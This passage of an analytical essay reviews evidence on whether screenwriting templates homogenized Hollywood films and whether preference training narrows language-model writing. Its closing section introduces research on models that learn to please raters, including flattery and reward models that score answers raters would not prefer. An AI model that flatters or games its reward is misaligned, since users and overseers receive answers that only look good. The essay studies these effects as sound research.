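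But Bork's defense is hard to test, because he applies the beats so flexibly that almost no film could count against them. When a visitor to his website asked for hit films that don't conform to the beats, he couldn't think of any. Later he brought up *Psycho*, in which the main character dies partway through, and suggested that a film that changes heroes might start a new story with its own beats.

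### Act structure before Snyder

The film historians David Bordwell and Kristin Thompson make a different objection, that regular structure is far older than Snyder. Bordwell (2010), in *Watching a movie, page by page*, credits the three-act structure to writers such as the Spanish playwright Lope de Vega, who recommended three acts in the seventeenth century. Screenwriting teachers often credit Aristotle, but he wrote only that a plot has a beginning, a middle and an end, and Greek plays had no acts. In 1979, Field's *Screenplay* set the lengths of the three acts for film at about 30, 60 and 30 minutes.

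Thompson thinks most Hollywood features have four parts. In the setup, the main characters form their goals. A complicating action changes those goals, a development section puts obstacles and delays in the characters' way, and a climax settles whether they succeed. In *Cognitive scientists 1, screenplay gurus 0*, Thompson describes studying ten films closely and timing another 90, ten from each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s. Most had four parts, each 25 to 35 minutes long. Longer films tended to have more parts rather than longer ones, so the 160-minute *Amadeus* has five. She also found exceptions, such as *The Pink Panther*, which has no turning point in its first 52 minutes.

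Snyder's largest divisions are almost the same as Field's and Thompson's. His act breaks on pages 25 and 85 come 23 and 77 percent of the way through a 110-page script, and his midpoint comes halfway. Field's breaks come at 25 and 75 percent, and Thompson's parts end at roughly 25, 50 and 75 percent. Snyder mainly added smaller events with exact positions, such as the line about the theme on page 5.

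#### Cutting's measurements

The psychologist James Cutting and two of his graduate students, Kaitlin Brunick and Jordan DeLong, looked for traces of Thompson's four parts in the editing of films. They measured the length of every shot in 143 Hollywood films from 1935 to 2005 and adjusted for running time. On average, shots were longest at the beginning and end of a film and at the three boundaries between its quarters. Shots in the middle of each quarter were up to 1.1 seconds shorter. Fades and dissolves were common early in films and again in the third quarter, where Thompson's development section often has to cover the passing of time. Thompson quotes their finding of "no obvious differences in these patterns for films of different eras."

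The great advantage of these measurements is that they don't require anyone to judge where a plot turns. But they are averaged across 143 films, so a pattern can be clear even if many individual films depart from it. A change in shot length is also only an indirect sign of a change in the story.

*Narrative theory and the dynamics of popular movies* (Cutting, 2016) extended the work to features such as music, movement and conversation in 150 films released across 75 years. Cutting concluded that popular films in English have had a consistent form for at least 70 years. He accepts that this makes them formulaic, but argues that a familiar form helps viewers follow a complicated story quickly. He also suspects that more complex schemes fit fewer films. This is a reason to doubt that fifteen beats describe films as well as four parts do.

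Research by Bordwell, Thompson and Cutting makes it very unlikely that Snyder introduced regular act structure to Hollywood. It does not show whether films have followed that structure more exactly since his book. The shot-length study covers films only up to 2005, the year the book was published, and none of these researchers timed Snyder's smaller beats.

#### Templates that writers never wrote down

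Films can have a regular structure without their writers following a manual. In *Caught in the acts*, Bordwell (2014) reports that historians have found little direct evidence of Hollywood writers planning in acts during the 1930s and 1940s. The clearest exception is a schedule that F. Scott Fitzgerald drew up in 1938 for his unfinished script *Infidelity*. It has three acts of 45, 50 and 25 pages, quite unlike Field's proportions. Thompson explains the regularity by arguing that most filmmakers learn by watching a great many films and pick up a sense of how long each part should be.

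Bordwell finds similar proportions in novels. He divides Robert Harris's *The Ghost* into parts of 83, 80, 93 and 74 pages, plus a five-page epilogue. He admits that other analysts might move his divisions by a few pages, and that he and the manual writers could be projecting the pattern onto the books. He thinks they aren't, because characters' decisions are usually emphatic moments that different analysts would recognize. But he knew what pattern he was looking for when he chose the breaks, so the even lengths are weaker evidence than Cutting's data on shots.

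Unlike habit, a written template can give the people who buy scripts a checklist. Bordwell originally wrote that story analysts could look for Field's turning points on certain pages and throw out scripts that lacked them. Greg Beal, who had employed hundreds of readers over 25 years, replied that he had never heard of anyone doing this, since readers have to write coverage of every script. Bordwell agreed that he had overstated the point, but still thought the template could shape what a reader expects. Such an influence would be a weaker optimization pressure than outright rejection, and harder to detect.

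#### How to test the beat sheet

Papalampidi, Keller and Lapata (2019), in *Movie Plot Analysis via Turning Point Identification*, trained a model to find turning points in plot synopses and then in the scenes of the screenplay. The model did better than guessing from each turning point's usual position. The positions are therefore regular enough to be a useful guide, but films vary enough that reading the story helps.

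To find out whether Snyder's book changed films, researchers would have to time the same beats in a random sample of films from before and after 2005. They would first need to agree on what counts as a beat. On David Bordwell's film website, Thompson explains that the turning points in *Jaws* are the decision not to hire the shark hunter Quint and the later decision to hire him, rather than the shark attacks. An analyst who timed the attacks would get different results.

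If Snyder's book had an effect, the small beats that Field left open should fall closer to the pages Snyder gave for them in later films than in earlier ones, while the act breaks should change less. Nobody seems to have published this comparison, so the central claim in the dispute remains untested.

It is also unclear whether audiences care. In *The Speed of Stories*, Laurino Dos Santos and Berger note that the little earlier research on the subject had found no relationship between a story's structure and its popularity. They split the dialogue of more than 40,000 films into 250-word blocks and measured how much the meaning changed from one block to the next. Films in which the meaning changed slowly in the first fifth and quickly in the last fifth had higher audience ratings. This is a correlation, and it concerns pace rather than page numbers, so a writer could use this pacing with or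 without Snyder's beats.

### Measuring the novelty of plots

Two research projects have tried to measure how new each film's content was compared with earlier films, one using keywords and the other plot summaries.

| | Sreenivasan | Dubourg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Films | 21,583 American films, 1929–1998 | 19,254 American films, over more than a century |
| Material | Keywords added by users of the film database IMDb | Plot summaries from Wikipedia and IMDb |
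| A film scores high if | Its keywords were rare in films up to then | Its summary differs from earlier summaries |
| Trend | Slight fall to 1945, rise in the 1960s | Rise during the twentieth century, then level |

#### Rare keywords

Users of IMDb tag films with keywords that range from "murder" to "coin-flipping-in-the-air". Sreenivasan (2013), in *Quantitative analysis of the evolution of novelty in cinema through crowdsourced keywords*, scored each film by how rare its keywords were at the time of its release:

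novelty = average over the film's keywords of −log P(w) / log N

N is the number of films up to and including this one, and P(w) is the share of them that have the keyword w. Suppose N is 10,000. A keyword found in 1,000 of those films scores 0.25, one found in 100 scores 0.5, and one that has never appeared before scores 1. A film with these three keywords would have a novelty of 0.58, which is about typical, since the most common score in every decade was between 0.53 and 0.63.

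Sreenivasan also scored pairs of keywords, because a film can combine familiar elements in a new way. Most pairs are rare, so these scores cluster much higher, around 0.9.

The typical film became slightly less novel between 1929 and 1945. Sreenivasan suggests this was because the major studios could make cinemas take their films in blocks, so even unoriginal films were sure to be shown. Novelty rose in the 1960s, when the studio system had broken up and television was competing for audiences. The novelty of action films jumped at about the time the James Bond series began. These explanations fit the dates, but he did not test them against others. The changes were modest, and the scores from different decades overlap heavily.

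He then compared novelty with box-office revenue for 1,680 films, measuring each film only against releases from the previous six months. Average revenue rose with novelty up to a score of about 0.8 and then fell. This resembles the prediction of a psychological theory that people enjoy moderate novelty more than either the banal or the radically unfamiliar. But few films scored above 0.8, and Sreenivasan says the decline is hard to establish. When he measured novelty using pairs of keywords, he found only a rise in revenue. The link between novelty and revenue is statistically significant but weak, about as informative as a correlation below 0.2.

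His result is therefore poor support for the idea that studios earn more by playing safe. It is not good evidence that original films earn more either, because popular films tend to have many more keywords. If fans add obscure details to the keywords of hits but not of forgotten films, success will raise the novelty score rather than the reverse. Sreenivasan partly reduced this problem in his historical trend by excluding films with ten or fewer keywords. His method also treats a label such as "independent-film" the same way as a story element.

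#### Unusual summaries

Dubourg, Mogoutov and Baumard (2023), in *Is Cinema Becoming Less and Less Innovative With Time*, measured innovation using plot summaries instead of keywords, because older films have fewer keywords. They used a language model to turn each summary into a long list of numbers, called a vector, so that summaries with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The similarity of two summaries is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way. A film's innovation score is 1 minus its average similarity to all earlier films. For example, a film with similarities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the only three earlier films would score 0.67.

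The average rose during the twentieth century and then leveled off. The curve that Dubourg and colleagues fitted to the yearly averages accounts for about 28 percent of their variation, compared with 18 percent for a straight line. This curve can bend only once, so it could not have shown a dip before 1945 followed by a recovery. The two projects therefore don't necessarily disagree about the early years.

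Copying an earlier film, which is what people complain about most, barely changes the score because the score is an average over thousands of films. If a new film had 10,000 predecessors and an average distance of 0.8 from them, making its plot identical to one of them would lower its score by only 0.00008. Because the method measures how far a film is from the typical earlier plot, a remake of a strange film would score as highly innovative.

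Changing the source of the summaries also changes the results a great deal. Scores based on IMDb summaries had a correlation of 0.28 with scores based on Wikipedia summaries of the same films, so one set accounts for about 8 percent of the variation in the other. The correlation with an older measure, which gives higher scores to unusual combinations of genres, was 0.04. Dubourg and colleagues cite both correlations as support for their method because neither is likely to be due to chance, but with thousands of films, even a negligible correlation can be statistically significant.

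The researchers found that films with awards scored higher on average. *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Pulp Fiction* scored well, but *Inception* scored low. When they shuffled the films among different years, average innovation became lower and flatter, which they take to mean that filmmakers actively try to depart from the past. But a gradual change in what films are about, such as the arrival of computers in stories, could produce the same contrast without anyone trying to be original.

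Dubourg and colleagues conclude that formulaic plots are no more common now than in the past. Their data can't support this if "formulaic" includes timing. Summaries of a heist film and a love story could be very different even if both scripts reach their low point on page 75. Sreenivasan's keywords don't record timing either, and the films in that study end in 1998, seven years before Snyder's book. Neither study tested whether beat sheets or test screenings changed anything.

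#### The emotional shape of stories

*The Shapes of Stories*, a personal project by Derin Savasan, is a little closer to Snyder's subject. Savasan divided 1,627 screenplays from 1980 to the present into twenty chunks each and used software to rate the emotion of each chunk. The resulting curves formed six groups, such as those that fall, rise and fall again. The share of films in each group barely changed from decade to decade.

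This is mild evidence that films did not converge on one template. But Savasan assigned every film to the shape it resembled most, so films within each group could have become more alike without changing the groups' shares. The curves also changed within genres. For example, dramas that rise steadily from misery to happiness became much rarer, which we would not expect if studios were all writing happier endings to please test audiences.

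### Sequels, adaptations and other causes

The clearest change is in source material. In *The Impact of Originality in a Transitioning Movie Industry*, an undergraduate thesis at Duke University, Graber-Lipperman (2019) counted the "non-original" films among the 25 highest-grossing in the United States each year. There were 10 in 2000, more than 20 in 2014 and 24 in 2018.

His broad definition covers sequels, remakes and films set in an existing fictional universe, but also films about well-known historical events and adaptations of novels. The figures also describe only the films that sold the most tickets, so the count would have risen if audiences had become more attached to familiar titles, even if studios had released the same mixture of films every year.

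Graber-Lipperman's explanation starts with the risk of choosing badly. Someone who buys a cinema ticket has to choose one film in advance, and a familiar title makes disappointment seem less likely. Studios face the same risk on a larger scale. Suderman likewise observes that studios had come to depend on a few very expensive films, which encourages them to repeat what has worked. Under these conditions, studios would favor franchises even if nobody had published a beat sheet.

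Franchises can also make plots and timing more alike. A studio with several directors on one series may want each film to match the others, and a sequel inherits its characters and much of its conflict. Since the number of successful franchise films grew just as Snyder's book was spreading, simply comparing films from before and after 2005 would not separate the two effects. Researchers could reduce the problem by comparing only original films, or by finding out which writers used the beat sheet.

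Foreign markets are another possible cause. A studio that expects to earn much of its money abroad has a reason to prefer famous characters and spectacle to jokes that are hard to translate. Graber-Lipperman counted only North American ticket sales, so he can't show how large this effect was. But he found that familiar titles came to dominate there too, which suggests that foreign demand is at most part of the explanation.

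The need to protect large investments seems the best supported of these causes for the change in source material. Templates could also have influenced the timing of plot events, because an executive worried about losing money might want both a known character and a catalyst on page 12.

### Simpler dialogue

Stephen Follows, whose work on script readers' scores came up earlier, has also studied how characters talk. In 2026 Follows, in *Are movies becoming more simplistic*, analyzed the subtitles of 64,332 films released up to 2022. His article gives the starting year as 1940 in one place and 1965 in another. He measured four things:

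- Vocabulary variety, meaning how long the dialogue goes on before it starts to repeat words, went down.
- The number of words in each block of subtitles also went down.
- The share of lines with only one to three words went up.
- Filler such as "you know" and "I mean" became much more common.

Real conversation may have changed in the same way, so Follows looked separately at films set in the 1800s. If writers were only copying the speech around them, dialogue in these films should have stayed much the same. Lines in these films also became shorter, which he takes as a sign that writing style changed. But the films' vocabulary declined less, and filler words became slightly rarer, so the growth in filler probably comes from modern characters talking like modern people.

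The lines may be shorter because subtitlers now break up text differently. Follows doubts that this matters much, because films set in the 1800s and films set in the present would then have changed alike on all four measures. But splitting the same speech into smaller blocks would shorten the lines without affecting vocabulary or filler. The two groups of films moved together on line length and diverged on vocabulary and filler, which is what a change in subtitling would produce. Someone would have to measure the original scripts to settle the question.

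The simplicity that Follows measured is different from sameness. A thousand films with small vocabularies could each use a different one. He could use the same subtitles to test whether films became more alike, by checking whether a computer is less accurate at telling recent films apart by their dialogue than older ones.

### Scripts for distracted viewers

In January 2026 the actor Matt Damon, who had just made the police thriller *The Rip* for Netflix, told the podcaster Joe Rogan about a new pressure on dialogue. According to DW, he said Netflix had suggested, "It wouldn't be terrible if you reiterated the plot three or four times", because people look at their phones while watching. Semafor's *Streaming giants push filmmakers to adapt to ‘double screening’* (2026) called this habit "double screening".

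Anonymous screenwriters had made similar claims in 2024, according to The A.V. Club's *Matt Damon says Netflix asks creators to repeat the plot*. They said Netflix had told them to have characters announce what they were doing, so that people with the program on in the background could follow it. A frequently cited example comes from the romantic comedy *Irish Wish* (2024), in which a man the heroine has just brushed off replies that he is going to Bolivia to photograph an endangered lizard.

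Netflix executives denied in March that the company tells filmmakers to repeat plots for distracted viewers, laughing off the idea at a press event, according to TheWrap's *Netflix Execs Deny Mandated Plot Repeats for Distracted Viewers*. Dan Lin, Netflix's film chairman, said "There is no such principle" and added that its films don't repeat their plots. In *Denying it tells filmmakers to reiterate plots*, The A.V. Club set his denial beside the earlier reports and was plainly unconvinced.

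Damon and Lin could both be telling the truth. Damon described a suggestion, and individual executives can keep making the same request even if the company has no written rule. Several writers and a well-known actor have now given similar accounts, so some people at Netflix have probably asked for this. How often they ask and whether filmmakers comply are unknown. Lin's statement about the finished films would be easy to check by counting how often characters restate the plot in Netflix films and in cinema releases of the same genre and year.

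Streaming can't have started the general move towards more talk. The latest rise in the number of spoken words began in the mid-2000s, according to Follows, but Netflix didn't release its first original film until 2015. Streaming could have strengthened the trend, though.

Graber-Lipperman had expected streaming to be good for original films, because a subscriber who dislikes one can switch to another at no extra cost. But a film can therefore lose its audience at any moment. Damon said that action films traditionally save their biggest sequence for the third act, and that Netflix now asks for a big one in the first five minutes to keep people watching. Snyder wanted the first five pages, about five minutes of film, for the opening image and the theme, and put the final battle after page 85. If many filmmakers did what Netflix asks, their openings would become more alike while moving away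 from Snyder's beat sheet. A researcher who counted only his beats would then record more variety.

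## Experiments on whether preference training narrows what models write

Variety is easier to study in language models than in films. A researcher can give a model the same request a thousand times, then repeat this with copies its developer saved before and after each training step. Comparing the outputs helps test the earlier prediction that preference training leaves a model with less variety than its reference model. Researchers call a severe loss of variety mode collapse, because the outputs collapse onto the most common answer, or mode.

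### Measures of variety

Variety within a prompt is how much a model's answers to the same request differ. Variety across prompts is how much its answers to different requests differ, and variety across models is how much different models' answers differ. A model that always answers a request for a coffee joke with the same joke, and a request for a cat joke with another, has no variety within either prompt but some across the two.

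Researchers also have to decide what counts as a difference. The simplest measures count distinct words and short phrases. Measures of meaning subtract the answers' average similarity from 1, as Dubourg and colleagues did with plot summaries. Logical measures use software to check whether sentences in one answer contradict or follow from sentences in another. For stories, researchers can also count the different settings and character names. A model that retells one plot in new words each time will score high on measures of wording but low on measures of meaning.

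Another measure is the collision probability, the chance that two answers to the same prompt match. If a model writes one type of story 60 percent of the time and another 40 percent, the chance that two stories are of the same type is 0.6² + 0.4², or 52 percent. Dividing 1 by this probability gives the effective number of types, which is about 1.9 here and would be 2 if both types were equally common.

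None of these measures shows how much variety a model should have, which depends on the prompt. A question about the capital of France has one right answer, while a request for a story has many good ones. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) therefore divide a model's collision probability by the collision probability of people answering the same question. A ratio above 1 means the model repeats itself more than people do, and a ratio below 1 means its answers are too varied.

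### The early comparison on summaries

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues ran an early controlled experiment in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). They taught a seven-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts by imitating example summaries, which is called supervised fine-tuning. They then trained a copy further, using reinforcement learning against a reward model built from about 64,000 human comparisons. Each model wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts.

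The preference-trained model's summaries of any one post varied much less in wording and meaning than the supervised model's. The gap was smaller across summaries of different posts. The two models did not differ meaningfully on the logical measure. Preference training also improved the quality of the summaries, as judged by GPT-4.

The reward model alone does not explain all of the lost variety. Kirk and colleagues also used the reward model to pick the best of 16 summaries from the supervised model, and across posts the chosen summaries were at least as varied in words and meaning as ordinary supervised summaries. Increasing β, the weight on staying close to the reference model, should have preserved variety, but it reduced variety among outputs for the same prompt. Training can evidently produce a model that differs noticeably from the exact solution to the training objective.

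In early tests on general instructions, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in variety between supervised and preference-trained models. They suspected the cause was their measures, which suit short texts better than long answers. The 2023 result is therefore good evidence about short summaries, but it only weakly supports conclusions about longer text.

*Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024) compared 4,374 stories by OpenAI models and found that those from a newer version of GPT-3.5 were more generic and repetitive than those from earlier versions. The paper's suggested cause is too much alignment training, but comparing successive commercial models can't separate its effect from that of everything else OpenAI changed.

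### Typicality bias

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trace the loss of variety to the raters. Psychologists have found that people like what is familiar and tend to judge text as truer and better when it is easy to process. A rater with these habits will often choose the more conventional of two equally good answers, a tendency Zhang and colleagues call typicality bias.

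They measured how typical an answer is by the probability that a base model, one with pretraining only, assigns to its words. They took their ratings from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. This gave them 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal scores for correctness. They then estimated α in this formula:

P(A rated more helpful than B) = σ(α × (t(A) − t(B)))

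Here t is the average log probability per token, where a token is a word or part of one. An α of zero would mean that typicality made no difference. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to win than an answer one standard deviation less typical than its rival.

*Verbalized Sampling* also tests this more broadly, with five base models and four preference datasets. The base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in about 52 to 62 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance. The preferences came from GPT-4 in one dataset and from a mixture of sources in another, so the results are only partly evidence about people's preferences.

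The HelpSteer test is better, but correctness is only one part of quality. Raters are right to prefer a clear, well-organized answer, which is probably also more predictable than a muddled one, so some of the measured bias may be a reasonable preference for good writing.

#### How the bias sharpens the output

Suppose the reward for an answer y is its merit plus α log p_ref(y), where p_ref is again the reference model's probability. Putting this reward into the exact solution to the training objective gives:

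p_best(y) = p_ref(y)^γ × exp(merit(y)/β) / Z, where γ = 1 + α/β

The bias raises each reference probability to a power above 1. Among equally good answers, the merit term is the same and cancels out, so only the power changes their relative probabilities. Once the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, the common answers are more common and the rare ones rarer.

For example, if the reference model writes two equally good types of story 60 and 40 percent of the time, squaring those shares gives 0.36 and 0.16, and dividing each by their sum gives 69 and 31 percent.

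| Power γ | When it occurs | Type A | Type B | Chance that two stories are the same type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No typicality bias | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| 2 | α equals β | 69% | 31% | 57% |
| 5 | α is four times β | 88% | 12% | 79% |

A slight preference for the familiar is enough to cause this if the developer optimizes hard for it, even if no rater dislikes type B.

This example treats each type as a single text, but the formula applies to every text separately. If type A consists of three different stories at 20 percent each, and type B is one story at 40 percent, squaring lowers type A's share from 60 percent to 43 and raises type B's from 40 to 57. Sharpening favors the most predictable individual texts, so a stock story can become more likely than a kind of story that was more common but more varied.

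The size of the power in practice is harder to determine. The formula uses the probability of a whole answer, while Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average per token. If we ignored this difference, an α of 0.57 and a β of 0.1 would give a power of 6.7. But for an answer of 200 tokens, we should divide α by 200, which gives a power of 1.03 and would barely change a 60–40 split. The ratings are good evidence that the bias exists, but they do not show that it is strong enough to cause the collapse.

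A more direct test would be to train one copy of a model on ordinary ratings and another on ratings corrected for typicality, then compare how varied the two models' writing is.

Trained models retain some of the lost variety. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers with their probabilities, instead of one answer at a time, creative writing became 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) similarly reports that models can describe a range of responses but fail to produce it when sampled one response at a time, and attributes this failure to instruction tuning.

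*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* instead attributes the narrowing to the penalty for drifting from the reference model, which it says makes the trained model give too much weight to majority opinions. As shown earlier, a 60 to 40 split among raters can become 98 percent of outputs even when raters have no preference for familiar text. Both explanations can be right, because typicality bias and majority opinion can both narrow what the same model writes.

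### Which training step is responsible

Post-training consists of supervised fine-tuning, preference training and any later reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Researchers disagree about which step removes the most variety.

Some researchers attribute the loss of variety to preference training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) reports Liu's finding that supervised fine-tuning preserves variety and direct preference optimization reduces it. After direct preference optimization, for 40 to 79 percent of the questions in one test, all of a model's answers to a given question had essentially the same meaning. Peeperkorn and colleagues, who studied story writing, also found the steepest drop at direct preference optimization. Dang and colleagues, who studied reasoning, found that the loss occurred during supervised fine-tuning.

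*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) summarizes the last two results and offers a way to reconcile them. The researchers studied Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released copies from every step of three training routes. The Think route teaches the model to reason before answering, the Instruct route teaches it to answer directly, and RL-Zero applies only reinforcement learning to the base model. The researchers collected 16 answers per prompt on 15 kinds of task and measured how much the answers varied in meaning.

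| Change in variety, as a share of the base model's | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 points | −38 points | Not used |
| Direct preference optimization | −4 points | −23 points | Not used |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 points | −5 points | −7 points |
| Variety left | 38% | 34% | 93% |

The Think and Instruct routes use the same three steps but lose variety at different points. Karouzos and colleagues think the training data explain this. In the Think route, supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million worked answers from only two other models. The Instruct route trained the resulting model further on answers from a wider range of sources, which restored a median of 40 percent of the lost variety. Preference training then had more variety to remove than in the Think route.

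A study of one model will therefore attribute the loss of variety to whichever training step came while there was still variety to lose. The result can also depend on which kind of variety is measured. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* found that supervised and reward-based steps affect the model's choice of the next token differently from the variety of its finished outputs.

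The step where variety disappears may not be the original cause either. Olmo 3's supervised examples came from models that had already been through post-training. If preference training had narrowed what those models write, Olmo 3 could have become narrower by copying them. Language models also produced Olmo 3's preference pairs, so the 23-point loss in the Instruct route is not direct evidence about human raters.

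On creative writing, the number of effectively different stories per prompt fell from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 at the end of both the Think and Instruct training routes. In the Think route, variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on a measure of distinct phrases, while variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

A language model judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97 percent of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety in stories, but the judge preferred its stories only about half the time.

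Part of the loss of variety on other tasks came from removing mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues repeated the comparison using only correct answers. On one programming test, less than 10 percent of the loss remained, compared with 83 percent on a test of following precise instructions. Stories have no correct answers, so researchers can't make this comparison for them.

#### The lighthouse keeper

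Hamilton and Mimno (2026) searched training data for the source of one stock story in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*. They gave four models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, five short prompts such as "Tell me a story", and ran each prompt 1,000 times per model. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3 percent contained at least one of the same 11 words. Half of all the stories contained a lighthouse, and a quarter had a character called Elias. The name was about 900 times as frequent as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels.

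Only the Allen Institute's model, Olmo 3, has public training data. The 11 words were rare in its pretraining text, so Hamilton and Mimno searched the stories used in each later stage of training. For preference pairs, they counted only the chosen answer.

| Training step | Stories | Share with at least one of the 11 words |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| Direct preference optimization | 6,876 | 8.0% |
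| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

The words become more common in the later steps, which fits the idea that preference training promotes them. But even in those steps, about nine in ten stories contain none of them. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that frequency in the training data cannot explain why these stories dominate. They suggest that models may learn to avoid the copyrighted characters and adult content in many of the other stories, which leaves the lighthouse keeper as a safe choice.

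Hamilton and Mimno counted words but did not retrain a model without the lighthouse stories, so Mozo Quesada and colleagues go too far when they describe this work as tracing the pattern end to end. The count also leaves out the rejected answers. If lighthouses are equally common in the preferred and rejected answers, direct preference optimization should do little to favor them.

#### Predictable writing and the taste of model judges

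In September 2026, Nik Khah and Bahreini published *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, with evidence that points to supervised fine-tuning as a cause of narrower writing. They used two families of seven-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, and had the model from each training step write 20 stories for each of ten prompts. They then measured how well a base model from the other family could predict each story, token by token.

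When an outside model scored Zephyr's stories, the typical probability of the next token rose from about 12 percent for the base model to 21 percent after supervised fine-tuning. Direct preference optimization barely changed it. OLMo-2 showed a similar but smaller change. But when each family's own final model scored the stories, they kept becoming more predictable during preference training. The outside model may not detect habits particular to one family.

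Nik Khah and Bahreini also tested whether the models came to favor predictable writing when they acted as judges. Developers use models as raters, so if a judge gave predictable stories higher ratings, training on those ratings could lead the next model to write even more of them.

Each model judged 200 pairs of stories written by the other model family. When the models were asked which story was better, the best estimate was that post-training increased no model's preference for the more predictable story by even one percentage point. Ten prompts are too few to rule out an increase of about five points for the pairs that differed most. The evidence that post-training changed these models' writing is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it changed which stories they prefer.

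Training also made the judges more sensitive to a story's length and to which story came first, and they became unreliable when asked which story was "more creative". In one test, Zephyr's supervised model chose a story with its words in random order over the original 87 percent of the time.

Nik Khah and Bahreini did not test human raters, so these results don't contradict typicality bias in people. They do show that a model can start to write more predictably without also starting to rate predictable text higher.

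### Models that did not collapse

Preference training does not always reduce variety. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) reports experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that measured how many answers differed in a way that matters for the task. This number did not collapse after preference training, and sometimes rose. However, the starting model had already been through post-training, so it may have lost much of its variety before the experiment began, as in Olmo 3's Think route.

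Skobelev and colleagues show that supervised fine-tuning does not necessarily narrow what a model writes either. They compared the answers of four small instruction-tuned models with people's answers to three large social surveys. Before further training, three of the four models gave repeated answers more often than people did, with median collision ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. On programming problems, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one model's solutions were more varied than those of the human programmers.

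The researchers then fine-tuned the models on human answers. With enough examples, the ratios moved towards 1 from above and below. The researchers also proved that a model whose distribution of answers is close enough to the human distribution must have nearly the same collision probability.

The result from Skobelev and colleagues helps with the dispute over training steps, although they did not study preference training or stories. It suggests that supervised fine-tuning moves the variety of a model's answers towards that of its training examples. Answers from thousands of people are much more varied than millions of answers from two models.

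### Different models, similar answers

Different chatbots may offer a user much the same ideas. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 100 open-ended requests from real users to more than 70 models and reported results for 25 of the models in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times. When asked for a metaphor about time, the 25 models gave 1,250 answers that formed two main groups. The larger group described time as a river, and the smaller described it as a weaver.

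The average similarity in meaning between answers from two different models ranged from 71 to 82 percent. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case. Jiang and colleagues report 10 to 20 percent similarity for randomly paired answers, but most of those pairs were answers to different requests. Any two descriptions of a phone case will have something in common. A fairer comparison would use 25 people, each writing about the same phone case.

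The cause of the convergence is unknown. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may use similar data or train on other models' output. Sharpening could also produce convergence without contact between developers. Suppose one base model favors the river metaphor by 60 to 40 and another by 55 to 45. The chance that an answer from one matches an answer from the other is 51 percent. If training raises both models' probabilities to the power of 5 and rescales them to sum to 1, that chance rises to 68 percent. Two models trained on the same human writing can therefore become more alike because training strengthens a preference they already shared.

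Jiang and colleagues also collected 25 human judgments on each item. Reward models and model judges matched human ratings less well where people disagreed about answers of similar overall quality. A single score is least able to represent what different people like on those requests.

#### Poems and characters' names

Larger samples show that models also differ in the words they use. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, 2026) draws on more than 1.1 million poems from 16 open models, covering 15 poetic forms and 248 subjects. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40 percent of its poems. But Google's Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26 to 53 percent of theirs, and no other model used it in more than 2 percent.

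The models had much larger vocabularies than they usually used. The most common 1 percent of content words accounted for 46 to 62 percent of word appearances, depending on the model, compared with 25 percent in 1,442 published human poems. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the collections of model poems were larger, and a larger collection contains more rare words, so its top 1 percent includes more words. Published poets are also an unusually skilled group, as Matthews and Hamilton note. They tested only finished models, so their results can't show which training step created the habits.

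Mozo Quesada and colleagues measured how often models repeat characters' names. Their full study covers 44,782 stories by 20 models in four languages. With ordinary prompts, two characters drawn from a model's stories had the same name 7.3 percent of the time on average, as if the model chose among about 14 equally common names. The favorite names varied by model and language.

When the researchers banned the most overused names, models overused others instead. Mozo Quesada and colleagues found the same when a model wrote the story first and named its characters afterwards. Removing Elias from the training data might therefore only lead models to overuse another name for their lighthouse keepers.

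### Comparison with the film evidence

The studies of film novelty compared films from decades in which much else was changing. To isolate the effect of test screenings, a researcher would need a comparable film industry that had never used them. Researchers who study language models can vary the preference training and hold almost everything else fixed, as Kirk and colleagues did.

In that experiment, the trained model's output varied less than the reference model's in words and meaning, as predicted, but not in logic. In Olmo 3, much of the loss of variety had already happened during supervised fine-tuning, when the model was imitating examples and nobody was rating its output.

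Thompson thinks filmmakers learn structure by absorbing many earlier films, and supervised fine-tuning is more like that than like a test screening. Someone who blames the raters when chatbots keep writing about lighthouses may be making the same mistake as a critic who blames *Save the Cat!* for every similar blockbuster. Unlike film critics, model researchers can separate the causes by retraining one model with different examples, different raters or a different β and counting the lighthouse stories again.

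## Experiments on whether models learn to please raters

Experiments point to three reasons why a model trained on human preferences can earn a higher score without giving better answers. Raters may like something that makes an answer worse, such as flattery. They may be unable to check whether an answer is right. Or the reward model may mispredict raters' choices and give high scores to text they would not have preferred. Test audiences share only some of these problems.

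### When the reward model predicts raters wrongly

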